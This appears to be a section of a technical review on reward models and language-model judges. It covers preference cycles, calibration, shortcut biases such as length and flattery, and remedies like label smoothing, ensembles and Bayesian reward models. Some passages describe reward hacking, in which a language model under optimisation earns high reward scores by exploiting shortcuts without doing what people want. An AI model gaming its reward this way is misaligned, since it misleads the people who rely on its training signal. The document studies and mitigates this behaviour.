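### Rates for language models as judges

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) examines how the format of a judge's feedback affects its verdicts. In one test, two Llama 3 models compared pairs of UltraFeedback responses, and the researchers varied the order to limit position bias. They counted a violation when a judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C, so a tie between A and C could count. They also used HelpSteer2, but their table of violation rates covers only UltraFeedback.

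*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Its cycle rates are for three language models that judged such answers, not for the people who supplied the preferences. In *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), language models compared every pair of the four responses to each RewardBench 2 prompt.

The table's last column shows how often a judge's comparisons would have to match a single underlying order for noise alone to produce the observed rate.

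| Study | Judge | Unit | Cycle rate | Consistency implied by noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Triple | 10.8% | 88% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | Triple | 7.6% | 92% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Triple | 4.7% | 95% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4-Scout | Triple | 12.2% | 86% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-flash | Triple | 15.3% | 81% |
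| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Set of four | 5.0% | 98% |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Set of four | 8.2% | 97% |

Jahan and colleagues classify triples that do not form a chain as untestable. If they also left those triples out of the rate, their three judges would have to be 98%, 95% and 94% consistent, respectively.

The three judges agreed with the human labels between 68% and 69% of the time, although their cycle rates differ by a factor of three. A lower cycle rate therefore didn't mean closer agreement with people. If GPT-4o's disagreements with people were all independent errors around one true order, about 21% of triples would form a cycle (0.69 × 0.31), but only 4.7% did. Many of the disagreements must follow a pattern or come from the human labels. For instance, in 248 of 419 disagreements, GPT-4o chose the longer answer where people chose the shorter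 one, and a judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle.

### Ties and position bias

Judges who have to choose between equally good responses produce cycles by chance. Tripathi and colleagues gave four judges pairs of responses that followed instructions equally well. The judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases when they compared the two responses directly, but gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases when they scored each response separately.

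The wording of the prompt also affects how often cycles appear. The judge Qwen3-32B produced cycles in 6.7% of sets with one prompt and 2.3% with a more cautious one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues explain that cautious prompts lead to more ties, which leave fewer preferences that could form a cycle. The labels were also less accurate with the cautious prompt, at 76.8% compared with 85.7%.

Position bias can produce cycles too. Jahan and colleagues illustrate their test with the pairs A–B, B–C and C–A. A judge that saw the pairs in that order and always picked the first response would produce a cycle in every triple. Swapping the order of the answers lowered the accuracy of Llama-4-Scout and Gemini-2.5-flash by about two percentage points but hardly changed the accuracy of GPT-4o, which had the lowest cycle rate. Three models are too few to establish a link, but *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026),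 a study of 20 language models, also found that strong position bias makes cycles more likely.

In that study, more capable models had fewer cycles in their choices on Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Without the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. More capable models also had stronger preferences. By the formula above, stronger preferences produce fewer chance cycles, so the trend doesn't show that true cycles become rarer.

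### Why rates for people are scarce

Measuring how often human preferences form cycles requires people to compare all three pairs in a triple, and many preference datasets cannot contain a cycle. More than 95% of the comparisons in LFQA-HP-1M come from SHP-2, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. One comment counts as preferred to another if it appeared later but has a higher vote score. Each comment has a single score, so these labels cannot form a cycle.

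Rankings also hide inconsistency. Tripathi and colleagues had the Llama 3 models rank three responses, then replaced one of them. The order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of samples, depending on the model and on where the replaced response stood. Each ranking was free of cycles, but the models' preference between the two unchanged responses depended on the third.

### Cycles as random error

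Liu, Zhang and colleagues treat cycles as random error and remove them before training. A judge compares every pair in a group of responses. An algorithm then looks for a ranking that contradicts as few of the judge's verdicts as possible and deletes the verdicts that contradict it. Each response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

They argue that wrong verdicts appear in more cycles than correct ones. Suppose ten responses have a true order, the judge is right 80% of the time, and it wrongly prefers the worst response to the best. Each of the eight responses in between then forms a cycle with the best and worst if the judge ranks it correctly against both, which gives about five cycles on average (8 × 0.8²). A correct verdict appears in at most about 1.3 cycles on average (8 × 0.8 × 0.2).

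In simulations with eight to twelve responses, 85% of the deleted verdicts were errors, compared with 20% of all verdicts. But the simulations contained no true cycles, so they only show that the method finds errors when every cycle comes from an error. Whether every cycle in real preference data comes from an error is still in dispute.

The researchers also trained language models with these rewards. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 52.9% on the benchmark Arena-Hard, compared with 51.6% when the reward was each response's plain win rate. Both figures are averages over five runs, which varied by about one point. HodgeRank, which splits preferences into scores and a cyclic remainder, reached 52.5%. These gains are small, and even larger ones would not settle the dispute, because any method that gives each response one number has to discard the cyclic part of the verdicts, whether it is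 noise or not.

Another result fits the noise model poorly. Reversing conflicting verdicts instead of deleting them lowered the score to 51.0%. If most of these verdicts were errors about a true order, reversal should have helped, because reversing a wrong verdict makes it right. The paper takes the drop as a sign of uncertainty rather than firmly held wrong beliefs. The result makes more sense if many of the conflicts involve near-ties, where neither verdict is clearly right.

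According to the paper, true cycles can occur because responses can excel in different respects. In those cases, the method would delete valid preferences. Repeating the comparisons would help distinguish true cycles from noise, because a cycle that arose by chance should not keep recurring.

### Cycles as a mixture of consistent orderings

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) argues that noise around a single ordering cannot explain the inconsistencies in language models' preferences. Seven open-weight models compared every pair among 50 items many times on four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city and the isotope with the longer half-life.

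The researchers measured how far the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity, rather than counting cycles, and compared the result with simulated choices from a single ordering plus noise. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real choices violated the condition by more than the simulated ones. The excess remained when the researchers held the prompt and the order of presentation fixed, so position bias alone cannot explain it. The excess was about 9 percentage points per triple for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

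Preferences can violate this condition without forming a cycle. If a model chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 80% of the time, it breaks the condition by 10 points, but its preferences still follow the order A, B, C. The Bradley–Terry formula cannot match all three probabilities, but its errors here are not evidence of a cycle.

To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fitted a model with up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores. For each choice, the model draws one set at random and applies the Bradley–Terry formula with some extra noise. In most cases, this mixture predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single set of scores did. It improved predictions most on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

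The mixture does not account for every violation. Fitting the mixture produced only one set of scores for Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas and for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, but their choices broke the condition by about 3 and 8 points more, respectively, than noise can explain. The researchers also cannot distinguish a mixture from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

A mixture also does not always reflect different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. These orderings conflict on a matter of fact, and a judge with such conflicts would supply wrong labels. In human answers to the car dilemmas, by contrast, the main ordering protects children and pregnant women (59% of choices), and another protects law-abiding people of high status (26%). Those answers come from many people, so the orderings may simply reflect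 disagreement between them.

### The same dispute in psychology

Psychologists had already argued over whether mixtures explain individual people's apparent cycles. *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), by Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober, reconsidered data from more than 20 studies of intransitive choice, a line of research going back to Tversky's gambles. Researchers had often inferred a cycle when someone chose A over B, B over C and C over A more than half the time each. But a person who switches at random between the three rankings in Condorcet's example would make each of those choices two-thirds of the time, even though each ranking is consistent.

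Regenwetter and colleagues therefore asked whether any mixture of rankings could produce the observed choices. For three options, this requires the shares choosing A over B, B over C and C over A to add up to no more than 200%, the same limit that applies to a group of consistent voters. They found that data from many of the studies fit transitive preferences that vary over time.

Michael Birnbaum replied in the same year that average choice shares can conceal true cycles. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in half of all sessions, and the reverse in the other half. Every share is then 50%, which passes the test, although the choices in every session are cyclic. Birnbaum proposed analysing the pattern of answers within each session instead. Regenwetter and colleagues answered that this approach relies on similar assumptions about independent sampling, and that the number of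 possible patterns grows too quickly with the number of options.

A reward model's calibration depends more on the average share of people who prefer each response than on what causes those shares. If 60% of people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, a mixture of rankings can fully explain the choices, but a reward model fitted to them still predicts 50% for each pair, which is off by 10 percentage points. Cycles that arise by chance from having only one label per pair need not cause this error, because the underlying shares may fit a single set of scores perfectly.

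### How Skywork-Reward-V2 handles contradictory labels

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and trained Bradley–Terry reward models on a curated subset of 26 million. They started with pairs whose labels people had verified under a strict protocol. They then found the verified pairs that the current reward model ordered wrongly or with low confidence, and retrieved up to eight similar pairs for each. Language models relabelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples. The researchers repeated this process eight times.

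They checked the much larger remainder automatically. They kept a pair if its label matched the best reward model's preference, and otherwise had language models judge it again. A further check used a reward model trained only on human-verified labels. A pair passed if its label matched this model's preference and that of either the language models or the best reward model.

All pairs that pass this further check agree with one set of scores, so they cannot form a cycle. The check removes both labelling mistakes and true cycles without distinguishing between them. It may also remove honest minority choices, which would make the trained model overconfident about individual annotators' choices.

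Liu, Zeng and colleagues also reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added these pairs to the training data. This raised the average benchmark score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the discarded labels were wrong by the benchmarks' standards. They did not verify the reversed labels further and warn that some may be noisy.

Combining people and language models also raised agreement to 93% on objective pairs and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people alone and 75% and 63% for language models alone. These figures don't measure how common cycles are, because agreement compares labels for the same pair, while a cycle involves three different pairs. Annotators who all share a cyclic preference would agree on every pair, and two groups with opposite rankings would often disagree even though neither group's preferences contain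 a cycle.

### How much miscalibration cycles could explain

For a generous estimate, suppose that none of the observed cycles come from noise and that all of them come from symmetric cycles, in which each response beats the next with probability 0.5 + e. With one label per pair, the labels form a cycle with probability 0.25 + 3e², and the reward model's prediction for each pair is off by e. The ratio of error to cycle rate is highest when e is about 0.29, where each percentage point of cycles corresponds to 0.58 percentage points of average error. The asymmetric cycle from the previous section gives nearly the same ratio, 0.59.

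The average error per pair would then be about 3 points at GPT-4o's rate of 4.7% and about 9 points at Gemini-2.5-flash's rate of 15.3%. For the sets of four, it would be at most about 2.5 points, because at most two of the four triples in a set with a cycle are cyclic.

Allowing for noise makes these figures much smaller. If a judge gets 90% of comparisons right on ordinary triples, noise produces cycles in 9% of them. Llama-4-Scout's rate of 12.2% would then require only about 11% of triples to be true cycles, in which each option beats the next 70% of the time, for an average error of 2.3 points. If the judge gets 80% of comparisons right, noise alone produces more cycles than the researchers observed.

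The violations that Chawla and colleagues measured suggest errors of a similar size. A single set of scores that satisfies strong stochastic transitivity must be wrong by an average of at least a third of the violation per pair. On jokes, the task closest to judging responses, that minimum is between 0.4 and 1.9 points, depending on the model.

The effect on ECE is usually even smaller, because errors from cycles partly cancel out. By comparison, majority voting and score gaps that keep widening can each cause errors of 14 points or more. At the observed rates, cycles are therefore unlikely to be a main cause of miscalibration in reward models trained on labels from such judges.

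This estimate assumes that the training data covers all three pairs in each triple equally. If annotators never compare one of the pairs, the error on that pair can be far larger, like the 54-point error in the previous section. The estimate could also be too low for human preferences if people's choices contain more true cycles than language models' choices do.

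## How can the causes be told apart, and which remedies work?

Developers can often tell memorised labels, labelling errors and preference cycles apart with a few extra measurements, because each leaves different traces. Two other causes produce similar symptoms. A reward model may rely on shortcut features, such as length, that accompany good responses in the training data without making them good. It may also have to score responses unlike any it trained on.

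### Shortcut features

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five shortcuts: length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user and vagueness. For each shortcut, a language model rewrote responses to add the feature, then rewrote them again to remove it, so both versions had traces of rewriting. Annotators compared 100 pairs per feature, with three judgments per pair. The researchers gave the same pairs to four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset and to three general-purpose language models acting as judges.

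The models' choices conflicted with the annotators' majority in 39.4% of cases. For the reward models, the rate was above 50% on jargon and vagueness but about 15% on list formatting, which people also liked. This is an error rate, although the paper calls it a miscalibration rate. A model that made the same choices with 60% confidence in each would be almost perfectly calibrated on these pairs.

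The researchers also examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model with no other information about the responses should therefore give lists a bonus of 0.64 points and jargon a bonus of 0.18. The rewritten pairs differ in little except the feature, so even the bonus of 0.18 could make a model score the jargon version higher nearly every time, with only 54% confidence. A model that almost always favors one version may have correctly learned a weak pattern.

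This is why a shortcut can go undetected in a standard calibration test. If lists also win 65.5% of the time in the held-out pairs, the bonus for lists improves the predictions. It becomes an error when lists are no longer correlated with quality.

Reward models can also use the identity of the chatbot that wrote a response as a shortcut. In PRISM, which has responses from 21 chatbots, Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models did much worse on unseen pairs in which the user had rejected a response from a generally well-liked chatbot. Training on those pairs made the gap smaller, which suggests that the models had learned to infer how well liked each chatbot was from its style and then memorised the exceptions. The models also favoured responses that complied with a request and had to memorise the cases where users preferred a refusal.

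In COMMUNITY, each set of responses comes from only one chatbot, but the reward models did poorly on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users came from a second wave of recruitment. The researchers found no difference in their English proficiency or the topics they discussed, and concluded that the models were memorising a trait of the sample. These findings are associations, and the study held out users but not chatbots, so its held-out pairs shared most of the patterns in the training data. The researchers recommend benchmarks that hold out whole user groups or whole chatbots.

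*CHARM* measures the same kind of favouritism by comparing a chatbot's win rate by reward scores with its expected win rate in Chatbot Arena. It divides the difference by the stronger chatbot's expected win rate. For one Skywork reward model, the result was 0.639 when Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO faced GPT-4o-mini. The stronger chatbot's expected win rate is at least 50%, so the win rate by reward scores was off by at least 32 percentage points. The overrated chatbots had all been trained with preference optimisation, which may have taught them the features that reward models overrate.

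### Responses unlike the training data

A reward model has to generalise from the comparisons it was trained on to whatever the language model produces during its own training. In reward hacking, the language model earns high scores without doing what people want. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this as a case of distribution shift, in which optimisation leads the language model to responses that the preference data barely covers.

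Shortcuts and distribution shift often cause miscalibration together. Suppose a reward model has learned five shortcuts, each of which adds half a point to a response's score. Training pairs seldom match a response that uses all five with one that uses none, so held-out data hardly tests that case. But training a language model on the scores rewards it for using all five at once. Its responses then score 2.5 points higher than equally good ones that use none, and the reward model gives them a 92% chance of being preferred when people would split evenly.

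Unfamiliar responses can also cause errors without any shortcut, for example when a model trained on short chats has to score computer code. To tell whether a shortcut or unfamiliarity is the cause, a developer can collect new pairs whose responses match on the suspected feature. If the predictions are right on matched pairs and wrong on unmatched ones, the feature is causing the errors.

### The traces each cause leaves

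The table lists what each cause should produce on its own. Unless otherwise noted, the tests use labels from the same source as the training data.

| Test | Memorised labels | Random labelling errors | Cycles | Shortcut features | Unfamiliar responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE on training and held-out pairs | Near zero on training pairs, high on held-out pairs | Low on both, which contain the same errors | Similar on both | Low on both | Low on both |
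| More passes over the data | Held-out ECE rises | No change until the model memorises the errors | No change | Little direct effect | Little direct effect |
| One temperature | Removes most of the error | No effect without more careful labels | No effect at the best fit | Little effect, because errors differ by feature | Little effect unless fitted on the new responses |
| Repeated labels | People split where the model is certain | Annotators contradict themselves | The same cycle recurs | People do not favour the feature in matched pairs | New labels contradict confident predictions |
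| Errors cluster in triples | No | No more than chance predicts | Yes | No | No |
| Fault appears only on new data | No | No | No | Usually | Yes |

Majority labels can produce the same pattern as the first column. A model trained on them is overconfident about individual annotators, and a single temperature nearly corrects this, as it would if the model had memorised labels. But this overconfidence is present from the first pass through the training data, and developers who still have the individual votes can also see it on the training pairs. It makes sense to check whether the labels are majority or individual votes before running any other test.

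### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a developer trains a reward model with three passes over 50,000 comparisons. Each comparison has one label, from a pool of annotators who agree with each other 73% of the time. On held-out pairs, the model is right 71% of the time, but its average confidence is 86%.

The model's training error is 5%. At this level of agreement, the lowest error a model can reach without memorising labels is about 16%, so this model has memorised some. The developer goes back to the version saved after the first pass through the training data, which is right on 72% of held-out pairs with an average confidence of 74%. Most of the overconfidence therefore arose during the later passes. Dividing the final model's score gaps by a single constant also lowers its average confidence to 71%.

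Errors in opposite directions could cancel out in that average, so the developer splits the held-out pairs by length. In 60% of them, the rescaled model scores the longer response higher, with 73% confidence, and is right 67% of the time. In the other 40%, it scores the shorter response higher, with 68% confidence, and is right 77% of the time. The model overrates length, and no single temperature can correct both groups, because it would have to lower confidence in the first and raise it in the second.

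Next, the developer shows 1,000 pairs to the same annotators twice, and they change their answer on 12% of them. If every change came from an error in one of the two answers, errors would reverse about 6% of labels, since 2 × 0.064 × 0.936 = 0.12. This would turn a true preference of 90% into a recorded 85%, so labelling errors matter less here than memorisation did.

Annotators also compare all three pairs in each of 300 triples, and the labels form a cycle in 40 (13%). Noise alone produces this rate when 84% of labels match a single order. When new annotators label those 40 triples, four show the same cycle again. Noise would produce about four such repeats, while truly cyclic preferences, with each response beating the next 70% of the time, would produce about 13.

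Finally, the developer collects labels for pairs of responses from the language model being trained. The rescaled reward model is 80% confident on these pairs but right only 60% of the time. On the pairs with responses of similar length, it is 70% confident and right 69% of the time. The overconfidence therefore comes from length, not from the new responses being unfamiliar. The language model has learned to write long responses, and the reward model overrates them.

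The developer should use the first-pass version and add comparisons in which the longer response loses. Paying annotators to work more carefully, or switching to a model that can represent cycles, would change little.

### Early stopping and temperature scaling

Early stopping prevents score gaps from becoming too wide, and temperature scaling shrinks them afterwards.

Held-out loss rises both when a model becomes less accurate and when it becomes overconfident. To distinguish these causes, the developer can fit a separate temperature for each saved version of the model and plot the held-out loss before and after rescaling. In an earlier example, a model with 72% accuracy and 85% confidence had a loss of 0.648, almost the same as the 0.647 of a model with 65% accuracy and 65% confidence. Dividing the first model's reward gaps by 1.84 lowers its loss to 0.593, while the second model's loss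 stays at 0.647. The part of the loss that rescaling removes comes from overconfidence. If the rescaled loss also rises from one training pass to the next, the ranking or the relative size of the gaps is getting worse too, and only stopping earlier or changing the training will help.

Shrinking the reward gaps helps any model that is overconfident on average, so an improvement after rescaling does not prove that the model memorised its labels. A more specific test is to take the temperature that corrects the held-out predictions and apply it to the training pairs. If the gaps are too wide because the model memorised labels, the training predictions will become badly underconfident.

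Temperature scaling makes little difference to a language model trained on the scores if the developer already tunes the penalty weight β, because adjusting β can undo any uniform rescaling. Stopping the reward model's training early can change the result because it changes which responses score higher.

### Changing the training loss

Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the recorded winner with 1 − ε. For a score gap m in the winner's favour, the loss becomes

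(1 − ε) × ℓ(m) + ε × ℓ(−m)

where ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) is the ordinary log-loss. This is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − ε, so the best gap is

m = log((1 − ε)/ε)

or 2.20 for ε = 0.1. A memorised label now pulls the gap towards 2.20, or 90% confidence, instead of towards infinity. Cohere's target of 0.999 is the same device with ε = 0.001.

On average, label smoothing has the same effect as flipping a share ε of the labels. Whether it improves calibration depends on how much the model memorises. Suppose 75% of people prefer the better response in every pair, and ε = 0.1. A model that has memorised all its training labels, and would otherwise approach 100% confidence on new pairs, stops near 90%, so it is overconfident by 15 points instead of 25. A model that learns the 75% rate from its labels would be calibrated without smoothing. With smoothing, it predicts 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 70% and is underconfident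 by 5 points.

Robust DPO, a version of DPO for noisy labels, uses a loss that pushes in the opposite direction. It assumes that a known share ε of labels are flipped and minimises

[(1 − ε) × ℓ(m) − ε × ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction cancels the effect of the flips. A label is correct with probability 1 − ε and contributes this loss, or is flipped with probability ε and contributes the same loss with m and −m exchanged. In the weighted sum, the ℓ(−m) terms cancel and the ℓ(m) terms add up to ℓ(m), so with enough data the corrected loss gives the same scores as clean labels would.

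On a single pair it behaves very differently. Because ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the corrected loss is equal to

ℓ(m) − m × ε/(1 − 2ε)

When ε = 0.1, this is the ordinary loss minus 0.125 times the gap, so it has no lower limit. A gap of 10 gives about −1.25 and a gap of 100 gives −12.5. At 99% confidence, the gradient towards a wider gap is still 0.135, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary loss, and it never falls below 0.125. A model that can memorise the pair will therefore keep widening the gap at a nearly constant rate.

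The table compares the three losses when 90% of people prefer a response but mistakes reverse 10% of the labels, so 82% of the recorded labels favor it.

| Loss | Prediction if the model learns the rate | Best gap for one memorised label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log-loss | 82% | Infinite, with a push that fades |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 76% | 2.20 |
| Noise-corrected, ε = 0.1 | 90% | Infinite, with a push that never fades |

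Only the corrected loss recovers the true 90%, but it is safe only with early stopping or a limit on the scores. Including the label flips in the predicted probability, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, is safer. With ε = 0.1, that loss can't fall below 0.105, so the gradient from a memorised label shrinks as it does with ordinary log-loss, although the optimal score gap is still infinite.

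A standard test can reject the corrected loss even when it is the right remedy. A model that correctly predicts 90% looks overconfident by 8 points if the held-out labels contain the same slips as the training labels. The test therefore needs labels that annotators gave with more care, and developers should estimate ε from repeated judgments. Choosing ε to minimise ordinary held-out loss would tend to give zero for a model that learns the recorded rates, since those rates already minimise that loss.

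### Ensembles and Bayesian reward models

An ensemble trains several reward models on the same data, usually from different random starting points, and combines their predictions. A Bayesian reward model keeps a probability distribution over its weights, and sampling from that distribution gives many versions of the model. In both cases, the individual models' predictions tend to differ only where the data doesn't determine the answer.

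How much an ensemble improves calibration depends on how its outputs are combined. Suppose five models give a pair of responses score gaps of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The average gap is 2, which implies a probability of 88%, but the average of the five probabilities is only 81%. Averaging probabilities lowers confidence where the models disagree, an effect that is lost when the scores are averaged first.

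Neither method helps with an error that all the versions share. If every member of an ensemble has learned to overrate length, they will agree, and their average will have the same error. The same holds if they all learn from the same majority votes, or if each assigns a single score to every response in a preference cycle. Disagreement between the members is therefore evidence of too little data or unfamiliar responses, but agreement does not rule out the other causes.

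In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) measured calibration directly. Their reward models are small neural networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units, that score simulated robot movements. The method trains a network briefly on a few comparisons and records how its weights change. It keeps the 200 directions that best describe those changes and represents uncertainty as a normal distribution over positions along them. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, updates this distribution after each new comparison.

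The researchers tested their method against an ensemble of five networks and three other ways of estimating uncertainty, giving each method 60 comparisons. Their method had the lowest ECE and the second-lowest Brier score, behind an ensemble that chose its own comparisons. The results come from one simulated walking task with three repetitions. The labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with no annotator mistakes or cycles, so the test covers only overconfidence from limited data.

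Part of the advantage may come from how often each method used the data. The Kalman filter learned from each comparison once, while the other methods retrained on all earlier comparisons after each new one, and such repetition widens score gaps. When the researchers trained robots on the results, they averaged rewards rather than probabilities, which discards much of what the uncertainty estimates add. The methods led to similar robot performance. None of them predicted labels from a crowd of human annotators well, which the researchers attribute to differing preferences that a single normal distribution cannot represent. The paper leaves open whether the approach would work for reward models built on large language models.

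Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, built a Bayesian model at that scale. It describes each response by non-negative feature strengths and multiplies them by non-negative weights that are the same for every response. The model treats both strengths and weights as random quantities, and training penalises departures from a prior that favours values near zero. This is meant to give spurious features almost no weight.

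The paper criticises ordinary reward models for overconfident scores but compares the methods on accuracy. The table shows its results for Gemma 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, after two training passes over 40,000 comparisons.

| Method | Held-out pairs from the same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% | 64.5% |
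| Label smoothing | 68.5% | 68.8% | 71.9% | 61.1% |
| Ensemble | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 65.2% |
| Bayesian model | 74.2% | 83.6% | 75.2% | 72.5% |

Label smoothing raised accuracy on one benchmark and lowered it on others. These results are weak evidence about its effect on calibration, because smoothing mainly changes confidence, which accuracy doesn't measure. The ensemble raised accuracy slightly on all four benchmarks.

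The Bayesian model's lead is much larger, and it stayed ahead of the ordinary model in a separate test with 10% to 40% label noise. On the hard subset of RM-Bench, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123. The Bayesian model seems to rely less on length as well as resist noise, but neither result shows whether its probabilities are calibrated.

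Duan and colleagues report that average benchmark accuracy rose by 12.2 points for one language model trained on its scores and 6.6 for another, but the eight benchmark results they list for each model imply average gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. A single trivia benchmark accounts for most of the first model's gain.

### Correcting for shortcuts

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, remove length bias from a finished reward model without further training. They assume that each score is the sum of the response's quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. They estimate the bonus at a given length by averaging the scores of responses of about that length, then subtract this estimate from each response's score. A more refined version uses local regression instead of an average. Neither version needs preference labels.

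Across 33 reward models, the refined version raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.1 points on average, with results ranging from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 9.2. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Models with a stronger length bias also had more of their choices reversed, as one would expect if the correction acts on the bias itself. For one of the language models tested, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using corrected scores to choose training pairs raised the length-adjusted win rate from 41.8% to 51.4%, although simply subtracting a fixed penalty per character achieved 50.0%.

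"Calibration" here means removing a bias from the scores, and the tests measured accuracy, agreement with other rankings, and the quality of the language models. Removing the bias could make the predicted probabilities better or worse calibrated. The method assumes that longer responses are no better on average. If annotators choose the longer response 60% of the time because it tends to be more complete, a score gap of 0.41 in its favour is correct, and removing it lowers the predicted probability to 50%. Huang and colleagues provide a constant that controls how much of the estimated bonus to subtract. A developer who wants calibrated probabilities could choose the constant that minimises log-loss on labels from the target population.

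Length bias can also favour shorter responses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise or wordy. An older model was right more often when the correct answer was wordy, while several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, did better when it was concise. A fixed penalty for length would make these newer models worse.

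Their own remedy adjusts the numbers from which the reward model calculates its score. They average these numbers separately over wordy and concise answers, and treat the difference between the averages as the direction that represents length. Removing each response's component along that direction before scoring narrowed the gap in accuracy between wordy and concise answers. The same method reduced a bias against answers that express uncertainty and a bias towards certain answer positions. It did not work well on biases towards excessive agreement with the user and towards particular chatbots' styles, perhaps because those features are hard to separate from real quality.

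Fein and colleagues also doubt that corrections fitted across all prompts carry over to choosing the best of several responses to one prompt. A reward model might show no overall link between length and score because the longest responses answer the hardest prompts, where all scores are low. It could still give the longest response to each prompt the highest score.

*CHARM* corrects the inflated scores a reward model gives a chatbot by adding a constant Δ to them. Δ is chosen so that the chatbot's average predicted probability of winning matches its Chatbot Arena win rate. The adjusted scores are then used to label 20,000 new pairs, on which the reward model is trained further. The Skywork reward model's accuracy on the chat questions in RM-Bench rose from 68.7% to 73.9%, compared with 68.9% after the same training without the adjustment. A reward model that had shown much less favouritism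 gained almost nothing, which supports the diagnosis that favouritism was a cause of Skywork's errors.

Relabeling discards the probabilities that the offset had corrected. Suppose a chatbot's true win rate is 40%, and Δ brings its predicted probability of winning to 40% on every pair. The method labels the higher-scoring response as the winner, so the chatbot loses all 20,000 comparisons. Further training on such labels can make the reward model overconfident again. Keeping the 40% as a soft target would avoid this.

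Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature loses. This halved the average difference between how often models and people chose such responses, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement on individual pairs fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. The two measures can differ widely. For example, if a model and a group of annotators each choose the wordy version in half of the pairs, but their choices are unrelated, their overall rates match even though they disagree on half of the pairs.

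The table lists what researchers measured for each remedy, including results from earlier sections.

| Remedy | Tests of predicted probabilities | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Proof for linear models; ECE of a language model on multiple-choice questions (Xie and colleagues) | Held-out loss and accuracy of reward models (Verhoeven and colleagues) |
| Rescaling score gaps | ECE of classifiers (Tao and colleagues) and of a reward model with two fitted constants (Peng and colleagues) | A single temperature leaves accuracy unchanged |
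| Reweighting datasets | ECE of reward models (Zeng and colleagues) | Accuracy, language model quality |
| Label smoothing | – | Accuracy (Duan and colleagues) |
| Separate error rate for each pair | – | Accuracy, language model quality (Xu and colleagues) |
| Ensembles | ECE and Brier score on a simulated robot (Zhou and Biyik) | Accuracy (Duan and colleagues) |
| Subspace inference | ECE and Brier score on a simulated robot (Zhou and Biyik) | Held-out log-likelihood, robot performance |
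| Bayesian non-negative model | – | Accuracy, language model quality (Duan and colleagues) |
| Subtracting a length bonus | – | Accuracy, chatbot rankings, language model quality (Huang and colleagues) |
| Offset for overrated chatbots | Win rates between chatbots (*CHARM*) | Accuracy, language model quality |
| Training pairs that penalise a shortcut | – | Disagreement with human majorities, accuracy (Bharadwaj and colleagues) |
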